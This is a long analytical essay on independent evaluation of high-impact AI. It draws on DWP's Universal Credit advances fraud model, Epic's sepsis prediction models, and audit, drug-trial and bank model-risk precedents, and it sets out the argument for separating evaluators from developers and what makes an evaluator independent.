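# Independent evaluation of high-impact AI: separating evaluators from developers

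## High-impact AI and the demand for independent evaluation

Independent evaluation of AI means that someone who did not build a system tests it, or judges the evidence about it, before an organisation relies on it and while it is in use. Governments increasingly ask for this where a system's output affects a person's rights or safety, as it can in decisions about benefits, medical care, jobs and policing. The practice is older than AI. Accountants, software engineers and bank supervisors each developed a version of it, mostly after expensive failures.

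### A fraud model and the people around it

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may ask for an advance of up to its full amount. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Fraud had been a serious problem. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's top civil servant, cited an auditors' finding from 2020 of around 100,000 fraudulent claims in 18 months. DWP has used a machine-learning model to flag suspicious advance requests since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

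DWP's transparency record of December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes how the model works. DWP trained a classifier on the outcomes of past requests. The classifier uses the data in a new claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to a member of staff, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. That person does not see the score or know whether the model sent the case, because the queue also contains a control group. DWP withholds the model's architecture, its training data and the number of requests it scores.

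DWP fills nearly every role. It is the developer (the record lists no third party) and the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its decisions. The head of the team that owns the model is its "senior responsible owner". US federal rules would require an official in roughly that position to sign a risk acceptance, a decision to use the system despite its remaining risks. The person affected is the claimant, who may have to find more evidence and wait longer for money, and can appeal against a refusal in the ordinary way. DWP was also the evaluator, the party that tests the system or judges the evidence about it.

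*Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment, covers a year of requests and compares groups using two ratios. The first is how often the model flags a group's requests, divided by how often it flags those of a comparison group. The second is the same ratio for how often staff refuse the flagged requests. DWP treats a ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 as notable. In an invented example, the model flags 6% of requests from people over 55 and 4% from people aged 35 to 44, so the first ratio is 1.5. If staff then refuse 30% of the older group's flagged requests and 40% of the younger group's, the second ratio is 0.75, and the model is flagging too many requests from older people.

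For claimants under 35, both ratios were above 1, which DWP interprets as the model following real fraud. For older groups, the model flagged more requests and was right less often. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, though staff were no more likely to refuse their requests afterwards. DWP found "minimal concerns of discrimination", judged it reasonable and proportionate to keep the model running, and promised to retrain it.

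That may well be the right decision, but DWP is judging its own product by its own standard, since a flag counts as correct when a DWP employee refuses the payment. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department measured, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. That analysis became public after DWP released it to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, under freedom of information law. A parliamentary committee then concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", as quoted in Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, and the department agreed to publish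 its bias analysis.

The model's status in late 2026 is less clear. In July 2026 DWP sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness, listed as the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). In October a minister said in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". A check before payment is arguably not an investigation, so the advances model may still be running. By November DWP was testing AI to pick Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

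### Which uses count as high-impact

For US federal agencies the line runs where Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, drew it. Vought signed this memorandum, known as M-25-21, as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies run themselves. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

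- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

An annex lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, assessing the risk that individuals pose in law enforcement, screening applicants for federal jobs, deciding whether someone stays eligible for a benefit, and detecting "fraudulent use or attempted use of government services". An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

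Vought's memorandum says a use of AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. What matters is whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action. If a US agency ran the advances model, it could argue that the score is not a basis for refusing anyone, since the person who refuses a claim never sees it. But the score determines who gets checked, and a check means time and paperwork for the claimant. This second argument seems stronger, because the memorandum covers "actions" as well as decisions and includes fraud detection in its list. An agency that wanted to keep the model out of the category could still give the first argument as its written justification.

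The definition excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, but it sets no minimum technical complexity for systems that learn from data. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) gives the example of a score that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to assess patients' risk. The score comes from logistic regression, a statistical method far older than the current wave of AI.

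### Testing, validation, review, audit and certification

These words describe different amounts of work. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checking things against requirements, defines testing as determining an object's characteristics according to a procedure. Testing the advances model means running it on a set of requests and counting the ones it flags.

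Verification and validation both concern whether a claim holds up. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, verification confirms that a statement about past results is true, and validation confirms that something is plausible for a specific intended use. DWP puts the model at around three times as effective at finding fraud risk as a random sample. Checking that figure for 2024–25 would be verification. Asking whether the model will do for next year's requests, when fraudsters may have changed their methods, would be validation. (Software engineers split the pair a little differently: verification asks whether a program meets its specification, validation whether it meets its users' needs.)

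A reviewer judges evidence that other people produced. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a public body that protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, examined the advances model over concerns about nationality. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) describes meetings, a site visit, documents and classified data that DWP showed IMA staff, but mentions no test by the IMA itself. The IMA satisfied itself that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model, and closed the matter. That finding concerns the model's inputs. A model that ignores nationality can still flag foreign nationals more often through other features correlated with it, and DWP's own figures had shown such a gap a year earlier. The IMA had discussed those figures with DWP and was still satisfied with the safeguards. A test on fresh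 data might or might not have supported that judgment.

In an audit, the auditor gathers evidence and reports how far a system meets requirements set beforehand. An audit may include testing. DWP's range of 0.80 to 1.25 could serve as such a requirement, but the department used it to prompt further thought rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or person meets a standard, and it is only as reliable as the testing or auditing behind it. Accreditation is an authority's confirmation that the body doing the checking is competent and impartial. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from DSIT, the UK's science and technology ministry, acknowledges that certificates of competence in checking AI already exist, but that none comes from an organisation accredited by the national accreditation service.

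Any of these activities can take as its object a model or the use of a model in a particular place, and the results can diverge. Vought defines a model as the component that turns inputs into outputs, whereas a system can include the business process around it. DWP's threefold advantage describes the model. It comes from comparing how staff decided flagged requests with how they decided a random sample, and it fits very different realities. If staff refuse 2% of random requests, they refuse about 6% of flagged ones, and 94 in every 100 people flagged had done nothing wrong in the department's eyes. If the random figure is 20%, a majority of flagged requests are bad. (Both percentages are invented.)

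Honest claimants whose requests the model flags wait a median of one extra day. In its fairness assessment, DWP credited the model with helping to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud. The National Audit Office put the savings at a more modest £4.4 million. Schofield then told the committee that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests, and that other controls had prevented much more. DWP has no programme of random checks to measure exactly how many advance requests are fraudulent, so the amount of fraud the model misses is also uncertain.

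Evaluating use is harder, partly because the setting changes. Under M-25-21, a change in a system's context or purpose can count as a significant modification that makes earlier evaluations misleading, even if the model is unchanged. An evaluator who sees only the model will miss such changes.

### Where the demand came from

Financial audit is the oldest of the precedents. After the crash of 1929, US securities law made companies that sell shares to the public have independent accountants examine their books. *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly*, from BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, directly compares people who check AI to auditors, because they test systems against agreed standards as an auditor checks accounts. The comparison is somewhat generous, since accountants have settled standards to check against and, as DSIT admits, the standards for AI are still developing.

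In safety-critical software, independent evaluation is called independent verification and validation. A separate team checks the code and its requirements alongside the developers. NASA set up a dedicated facility for this in 1993, following recommendations made after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have their statistical models validated by people who neither built nor used them. The regulators asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the incentive, competence and influence to bring about changes. This guidance is probably the closest ancestor of today's AI rules, because a credit-scoring model and a fraud classifier are much the same kind of system.

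Independent evaluation entered AI policy around 2019, when Canada began to require peer review of the more consequential automated decisions in its federal government. The EU and several US states later wrote their own rules. Congress told OMB in 2020 to write guidance on agencies' use of AI, and repeated the order in 2022 because no guidance had appeared. President Biden's 2023 executive order added a requirement for minimum risk practices, and OMB issued its first memorandum in March 2024. The Trump administration replaced that memorandum with M-25-21 a year later.

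Friedler and Selbst trace both memoranda to a decade of work by advocates, academics and industry on civil rights harms. Friedler helped write the White House blueprint that they treat as central to this history, and contributed to the Biden memorandum, so their account is partly a participant's, but its main observation is easy to check. The new administration gave less priority to bias and equity and merged two older categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", into "high-impact", but it kept the minimum practices and the rule that an agency must stop using AI that does not meet them. Because these requirements survived the change of government, they probably have support beyond one party.

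### The reasons governments give

The American reasons are mostly about harm and trust. Vought writes that rapid innovation must not come "at the expense of the American people", and warns of inaccurate or unreliable outputs, discrimination, use for unsuitable tasks, and deliberate manipulation by outsiders. As one of several safeguards, an independent reviewer inside the agency looks for gaps in the impact assessment (the document that sets out a system's purpose, data, benefits and risks) before an official accepts the risk.

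British ministers talk more about growth. DSIT argues that outside checks build confidence, that confidence leads firms to adopt AI, and that the checking is itself an industry worth about £1 billion in 2024 and potentially £18.8 billion by 2035. In the same document, DSIT gives two further reasons for outside checks: many firms lack the skills to check a system themselves, and the public cares as much about who did the checking as about how they did it.

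A check can serve one of these aims without serving the other. Finding errors helps the claimant even if nobody hears about the check, but a check can also promote adoption by reassuring people without finding anything. A government with both aims could therefore end up with a thriving market in weak checks. DSIT acknowledges that the quality of what the market sells is unclear, and cites an estimate that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves cause harm.

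*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise and perspectives that an internal team lacks. The group also warns that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what the assessor intends, and hard to foresee how people will use a system once it is deployed. Independence makes neither task easier.

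Suppose someone other than DWP had carried out the 2025 assessment of the advances model. It is not obvious whether a statistician from another part of the department, a consultancy on a DWP contract or the public auditor would have counted as independent. Someone would have had to appoint the evaluator, pay them and give them the data that DWP keeps from the public. The evaluator might then have reached the same verdict, or a harsher one that the department was free to set aside. We therefore need to find out what independence is, how institutions arrange it, and whether it changes which systems go into use and how well they work.

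## The argument for separation, premise by premise

The case for taking evaluation out of the developer's hands rests on four premises.

1. Developers' own evaluations tend to be too favourable.
2. An evaluator without the developer's stakes is less biased.
3. A separated evaluator can still see and understand enough.
4. What the evaluator finds changes the decision.

Separation improves decisions if all four premises are true, and probably does not if any one is false. If DWP's own assessment of its advances model was accurate, an outside evaluator would have repeated it at extra cost. An evaluator hoping for the department's next contract would also have had a stake in the findings. One without the claims data might have missed the disparities that DWP's staff found. A critical report does not help claimants if the department ignores it.

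Greater independence from the developer makes premise 2 easier to believe but premise 3 harder to believe. This section tests premise 1, and later sections test premises 2 to 4.

Many people who write about AI oversight more or less assume premise 1. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that practice in other industries. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI for developers, so they also have an interest in the matter. But anyone can check that record, and accounting and medicine have the best data.

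### Concealment, unconscious bias and selection

A developer's result can be too good because the developer hid something, because the people judging the evidence leaned towards the answer they wanted, or because they ran many tests and reported the best one. These causes have different remedies, so it matters which one produced the result.

Deliberate concealment is the hardest to measure because it leaves little evidence when it succeeds. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the companies that build the most capable AI largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. That control gives them the opportunity to conceal results but does not show that they do. Results can also go unpublished without being deliberately concealed. DWP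 did not volunteer its earlier analysis of disparities, but government departments leave most of their internal papers unpublished. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in a later section, probably comes closest to measuring deliberate misreporting.

The best evidence of unconscious bias comes from accountants. After the financial scandals of the early 2000s, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued that professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment with 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether to approve the company's accounting. Half were told that the company had hired them, and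 half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second.

That difference is modest and statistically not very secure (p = 0.037). When the auditors put their own values on the disputed items, those working for the company were again more generous, but not significantly so. However, only a line of text distinguished the two groups, and there was no client to please and no fee. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. Since the cases had no right answer, we cannot tell which group was nearer the truth, only that the employer's identity affected professional judgment where the rules left room for it.

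Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments, with people who were not professional auditors, to find out whether participants knew they were biased. In one, participants acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company and reported publicly on its value. They then gave a private estimate, and earned extra money if it was close to an expert panel's figure. In both experiments, participants' private estimates still leaned towards the side they had represented, so they seem to have believed their own advocacy.

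Evaluating a fraud classifier leaves at least as much room for judgment as these accounting cases did. Someone has to decide what counts as fraud, which groups to compare and how large a disparity is worth worrying about.

Selecting the best of several test results can overstate a system's performance even when the developer is honest and unbiased and the reported score is real. Suppose a classifier is right in 80% of all cases, and its developer tests it on 400 of them. The score will differ from 80% by chance, and the typical size of that difference, the standard error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. Suppose the developer runs ten independent tests, each on 400 fresh cases, and reports only the best score. The scores are approximately normally distributed, so the highest of ten will be on average about 1.54 standard errors above 80%. The reported score will therefore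 average about 80 + 1.54 × 2 = 83.1%, which overstates the classifier's accuracy by about 3 points.

Reporting the better of two tests overstates accuracy by about 1 point, and reporting the best of a hundred by about 5. Bigger test sets help a lot: with 10,000 cases in each, the best of ten is only 0.6 points too high. In practice a developer is more likely to try many versions of a model on a single test set and keep the top scorer. The versions then share much of their luck, since they all face the same cases, so the overstatement per attempt is smaller. But a developer can easily try hundreds of versions. An outsider who runs one test on held-out data, meaning cases the developer has never seen, should expect 80% and may wrongly suspect the developer of cheating. (An outsider who runs ten tests and publishes the worst makes the same mistake in the other direction. Academics who want attention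 for a paper have some reason to.)

### What drug trials add

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on whether interested parties get more favourable results. Cochrane, a non-profit network that compiles medical evidence, pooled 75 papers in its review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Together, those papers compare more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's drug or device worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent trials found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored trials would.

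Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Its reviewers looked for flaws of method, such as poor randomisation, that might explain the gap between sponsored and other studies, and did not find them. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. However, the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often. So a checklist of good methods would have missed the cause of the gap, at least partly because some of it lay in how the results were interpreted.

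These figures could have an innocent explanation, since companies may put their money into the better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same rivals but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's Effexor came out ahead of Eli Lilly's Prozac in twelve of the fourteen comparisons that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. Across the whole dataset, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

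Most of that gap came from selective publication. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the maker's drug did well, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added the unpublished trials. Differences in dose, length or type of patient explained little. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require pre-registration, which means publicly recording a trial before it starts. This closely resembles the best-of-ten problem, with companies choosing which trials to report. It also suggests that a register of every test a developer runs would remove much of the bias, even if the developer still did all the testing.

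Industry funding is still associated with favourable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Of the trials funded only by industry, 92% favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders. But both groups had industry funding, and trials with favourable results are probably cited more, so we can infer little about trials in general from these percentages.

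### The Epic sepsis model

For AI, the best-known comparison concerns sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

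Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. About one alert in eight was correct.

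Epic and the Michigan team had measured different things. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior author, Karandeep Singh, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore built a model to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would notice, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health authorities use, and discarded scores from after doctors had acted. Singh criticized Epic for choosing a definition that is no use to a hospital or its patients, but did not accuse it of getting its analysis wrong.

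Epic disputed the study. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that each hospital needs to do. This is a fair objection to the 18% and 67% figures, which depend on the threshold, although a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms at the expense of missing more sepsis. The objection does not apply to the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

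Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Wong, Otles and colleagues had counted the same 183 patients, whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, and thought that was too few. The model identified one such patient for every 38 alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what nurses would otherwise do with the time they spend responding to alerts.

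Nothing in the public record suggests that Epic hid a bad result. Billing codes are convenient, and they also made the results look good, so a team hoping for a good score had less reason than an outsider to question them. That would be unconscious bias of the kind Moore found in auditors, but an outsider couldn't distinguish it from a shortcut taken only for convenience. DWP made a comparable choice when it judged whether a flag was correct by whether its own staff refused the claim.

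### Newer comparisons

The sepsis model might have been an exception. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 outside studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table gives the AUCs for the five models with more than one outside study.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Outside figure (pooled) | Outside studies |
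|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |

Epic's figure is higher every time, but the gaps range from 0.15 to almost nothing. Some of the large gaps are also less reliable than they look. Two of the three outside studies of the end-of-life model covered only cancer patients. The third covered older adults in general and found an AUC of 0.82, which makes the gap half as large. Patel and colleagues list several explanations that don't involve dishonesty: a model can learn quirks of the data it was built on, patients differ between hospitals, and medical practice changes over time. They add that these problems are not unique to Epic.

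The newest large study goes against premise 1. Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022 and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The AUC was just below Epic's range at one system and above it at two.

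This case shows that a developer can report accurately, but I would not generalise far from it. Epic made the new estimate after outsiders had publicly criticised the old one in detail, and a developer without that experience may take less care.

The agreement is also partly due to shared assumptions. Version 2 learned from cases that met Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and the outside team used the same definition to judge its predictions. The team also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, and the model gives no reliable warning for those patients.

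Outside evaluators' figures need as much scrutiny as developers' figures. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan. For the same patients, its AUC was 0.82 when they judged each hospital visit as a whole and 0.72 when they judged every individual score over the full stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside AUCs for the first version have ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, so both critics and defenders of Epic could cite a respectable study.

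A model with a good AUC can also raise many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients version 2 flagged did not have sepsis. Epic's AUC was accurate, but a hospital that read only the AUC would have had little idea how many false alarms its staff would have to check.

Nobody seems to have assembled paired figures like these for systems used in hiring, policing or benefits. One obstacle is that developers rarely publish a test's exact conditions, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so outsiders cannot repeat it. For those fields, premise 1 rests largely on analogy with medicine. The analogy seems reasonable, since developers everywhere try many versions and use convenient labels, but the size of the overstatement could be quite different.

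### New data or new people

When an outsider gets a worse result, usually both the tester and the data have changed, and only the change of tester is relevant to independence.

Siontis and colleagues came close to separating the two in *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (2015). They took 127 newly published models for predicting medical risks and looked for later tests on new patients. Only 32 had been tested this way, and only 22 by entirely different authors. The median AUC fell by 0.04 when the new test shared authors with the original study, and by 0.05 when it did not.

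If we take those numbers at face value, new data account for most of the drop and new evaluators for about 0.01. Chance alone cannot explain the drop, because it would have pushed about as many models up as down, but 19 models lost at least 0.03 and none gained that much. The comparison between the two kinds of author is rough, because the sample of retested models is small and was not chosen at random. A researcher with a publication at stake is also under less pressure than a company with a product to sell, so the effect of changing the evaluator could well be larger for commercial AI.

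Even so, a developer who tests honestly on new patients will discover most of the problem without an outsider. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide to testing such models, advises that external validation, meaning a test on new patients, might not be needed immediately if the original data were large and representative and the developer's internal checks were sound. Premise 1 therefore tends to hold, but it supports the need for new data more directly than the need for a separate evaluator.

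### Developers' own interest in accurate tests

Developers can reasonably reply that a company which believes its own inflated figures will lose customers, face lawsuits and spend money on repairs when its product fails. It also knows the system better than anyone else and can afford to test it properly. On this view, a developer has more reason than an auditor to want accurate tests, since the auditor risks only a fee and a reputation.

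There is some evidence for this. Companies test drugs on animals before trying them on people, and a false success in animals can lead to a costly human trial. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage trial at $35 million. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal tests of these cholesterol-lowering drugs, found that industry-sponsored studies measured smaller benefits than other studies did, perhaps because companies would lose money on a mistake. But it also found that 18 of 19 studies with industry sponsorship drew conclusions favouring the drug, against 21 of 28 without it. With so few studies, the difference in conclusions could be chance, but a company can want accurate measurements for its own use and still describe them generously to others.

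The reply works best where failures are visible and the developer is liable for them. A bank that builds a poor credit model loses its own money on bad loans and finds out within a few years. But it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. Those applicants are harmed, and they usually cannot tell whether the model was at fault. Self-interest therefore gives the bank hardly any reason to measure mistaken rejections, though it has a strong reason to measure defaults.

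DWP's advances model has the same imbalance. The department loses money when the model misses a fraud, but a wrong flag harms honest claimants. Nobody tells these claimants or the staff handling their cases about the flag, so no complaint can reach the people who built the model.

Suppose, for example, that a faulty system would cost 1,000 people £500 each, or £500,000 in total, and that a £100,000 test would reveal the fault in time to prevent this. The test is worth doing. But if only one victim in ten can trace the loss to the system and win compensation, the developer expects to pay only £50,000, so it saves money by skipping the test. If every victim could trace the loss and win compensation, the developer would have a financial reason to run the test without being required to.

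Kalkar and colleagues favour independent evaluation but accept that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough. They would reserve outside evaluation for uses where, among other things, harm is severe or hard to reverse and the people affected are vulnerable or have little chance to contest a decision. Much high-impact AI fits that description, because the people whose benefits, jobs or treatment are at stake are seldom the developer's customers.

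Customers do not always press developers for accurate figures either. A hospital can compare a sepsis model's alerts with its patients' outcomes and has good reason to do so, but Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without first checking them on their own patients. A developer whose customers do not check has less to fear from an inflated figure. A sincere wish for accuracy may not be enough, since participants in Moore's experiments stood to earn money for an unbiased estimate and still did not produce one.

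## What makes an evaluator independent

Premise 2 is that an evaluator without the developer's stakes is less biased. To test this, we need some idea of what having no stake means. An evaluator is independent of particular people, in particular respects, and for a particular judgement, so calling an evaluator "independent" without specifying these tells us little.

Deciding whom an evaluator should be independent of is difficult because several parties may want a good result. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, describes the roles in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. The responsible party owns what is being examined, the engaging party commissions the examination, and the practitioner carries it out. DWP filled all three roles when it assessed its advances model. When an organisation buys its software, different parties fill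 these roles. A hospital's statisticians, for example, can be independent of Epic without being independent of the managers who chose Epic's sepsis model.

Whether an evaluator is independent also depends on what they are judging. Suppose a statistician helped DWP choose 0.80 to 1.25 as its acceptable range for the fairness ratios. The statistician could still independently check that DWP's code calculates the ratios correctly, but could not independently judge whether the range is sensible.

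*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators use their own judgement to choose methods and interpret results, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the test infrastructure. That seems right, but it leaves open which influences are undue, a question that engineers, bank supervisors and AI evaluators have each tried to answer.

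### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE, a professional association for engineers, publishes a standard for verifying and validating systems and software. The standard, IEEE 1012, divides independence into three parameters.

*Technical independence* means that the evaluators, who did not help build the system, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own methods and tools. They may share a tool with the developer if a separate one would cost too much, but they should test it first, since a faulty tool can cause both teams to miss the same error.

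*Managerial independence* means that the evaluators answer to a separate organisation from the one building the system. They decide which parts of the system to examine and how and when to do so, and they can report their findings without the developer's permission.

*Financial independence* means the developer does not control the evaluators' budget, so it cannot stop an awkward inquiry by letting the funding run out.

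An evaluator can be independent on any two of these parameters but not the third. The National Audit Office, for example, answers to Parliament and gets its budget from there, so it has managerial and financial independence from DWP. But if it had assessed the advances model using DWP's code and definition of a correct flag, it would have missed any mistakes that DWP's staff and the model shared, because that definition relies on the staff's decisions.

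If DWP let a university team with its own grant and methods study only claimants under 35, the team could do flawless work and still wrongly conclude that the model treats age fairly. DWP would have excluded the older claimants, whom the model flagged more often and with less reason.

Funding could also have made a difference. DWP lacked the data to measure any protected characteristic except age. An evaluator with its own tools and reporting line might want to survey flagged claimants about disability. If the money had to come from the team that owns the model, that team could prevent the survey by declining to pay for it, without interfering with any finding.

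These parameters describe relationships between organisations and do not cover the private interests of the people doing the work. An evaluator could satisfy all three while its staff own shares in the developer.

### Effective challenge

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7 and written with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), made "effective challenge" the guiding principle for managing model risk at banks. Under the guidance, critics need incentive, competence and influence for their challenge to lead to change.

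Incentive means the critics have reason to look for faults and no reason to overlook them. Under the 2011 guidance, validators generally had no stake in whether the model passed. Developers could do some of the validation, provided an independent party critically reviewed their work and did further checks. Competence means enough technical knowledge to criticise the model properly. Influence means enough authority, standing and support from senior managers to get problems fixed.

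The conditions for effective challenge correspond quite closely to premises 2, 3 and 4, so effective challenge is broader than independence. The Public Law Project had a strong incentive to find fault with DWP's use of machine learning, but it could influence the department only indirectly, through publicity and Parliament. DWP's analysts had the data and could speak directly to the people who run the model, but they worked for the department whose model they were judging.

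On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, but the people who provide it now need "appropriate expertise", "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

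The regulators have replaced "incentives" with "sufficient independence" and removed the description of validators with no stake in the result. They now say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. They still mention the conflicts of interest that can arise between the groups that develop models and those that validate them.

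The new guidance also has less legal force and a narrower scope. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that produce content or carry out tasks by themselves) but still covers ordinary credit-scoring models and fraud classifiers. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that rescinded the 2011 text, announced a plan to request information on banks' use of AI.

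The regulators have a point, because a bank can set up a separate validation department that only fills in forms. But rigour is harder to observe from outside than reporting lines, which anyone can look up. Moore's auditors were trained professionals, yet knowing who had hired them seems to have swayed them slightly, so I would not assume that rigour makes separation unnecessary.

### The AEF-1 conditions

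AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party AI evaluations, dates from December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations that Transluce, a non-profit, founded and chairs. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office, which oversees the largest AI models for the EU, has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

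AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a particular evaluation, so an organisation can meet them in one project and fall short in the next. They come to roughly this:

- **Access.** The evaluator can at least put its own open-ended queries to the system, and ideally can inspect the model's internals.
- **Resources.** There is enough time for a thorough assessment, and enough computing power to follow up on early results.
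- **Analytic autonomy.** The evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of the findings.
- **Transparency.** The report explains the methods and results well enough for readers to interpret them.
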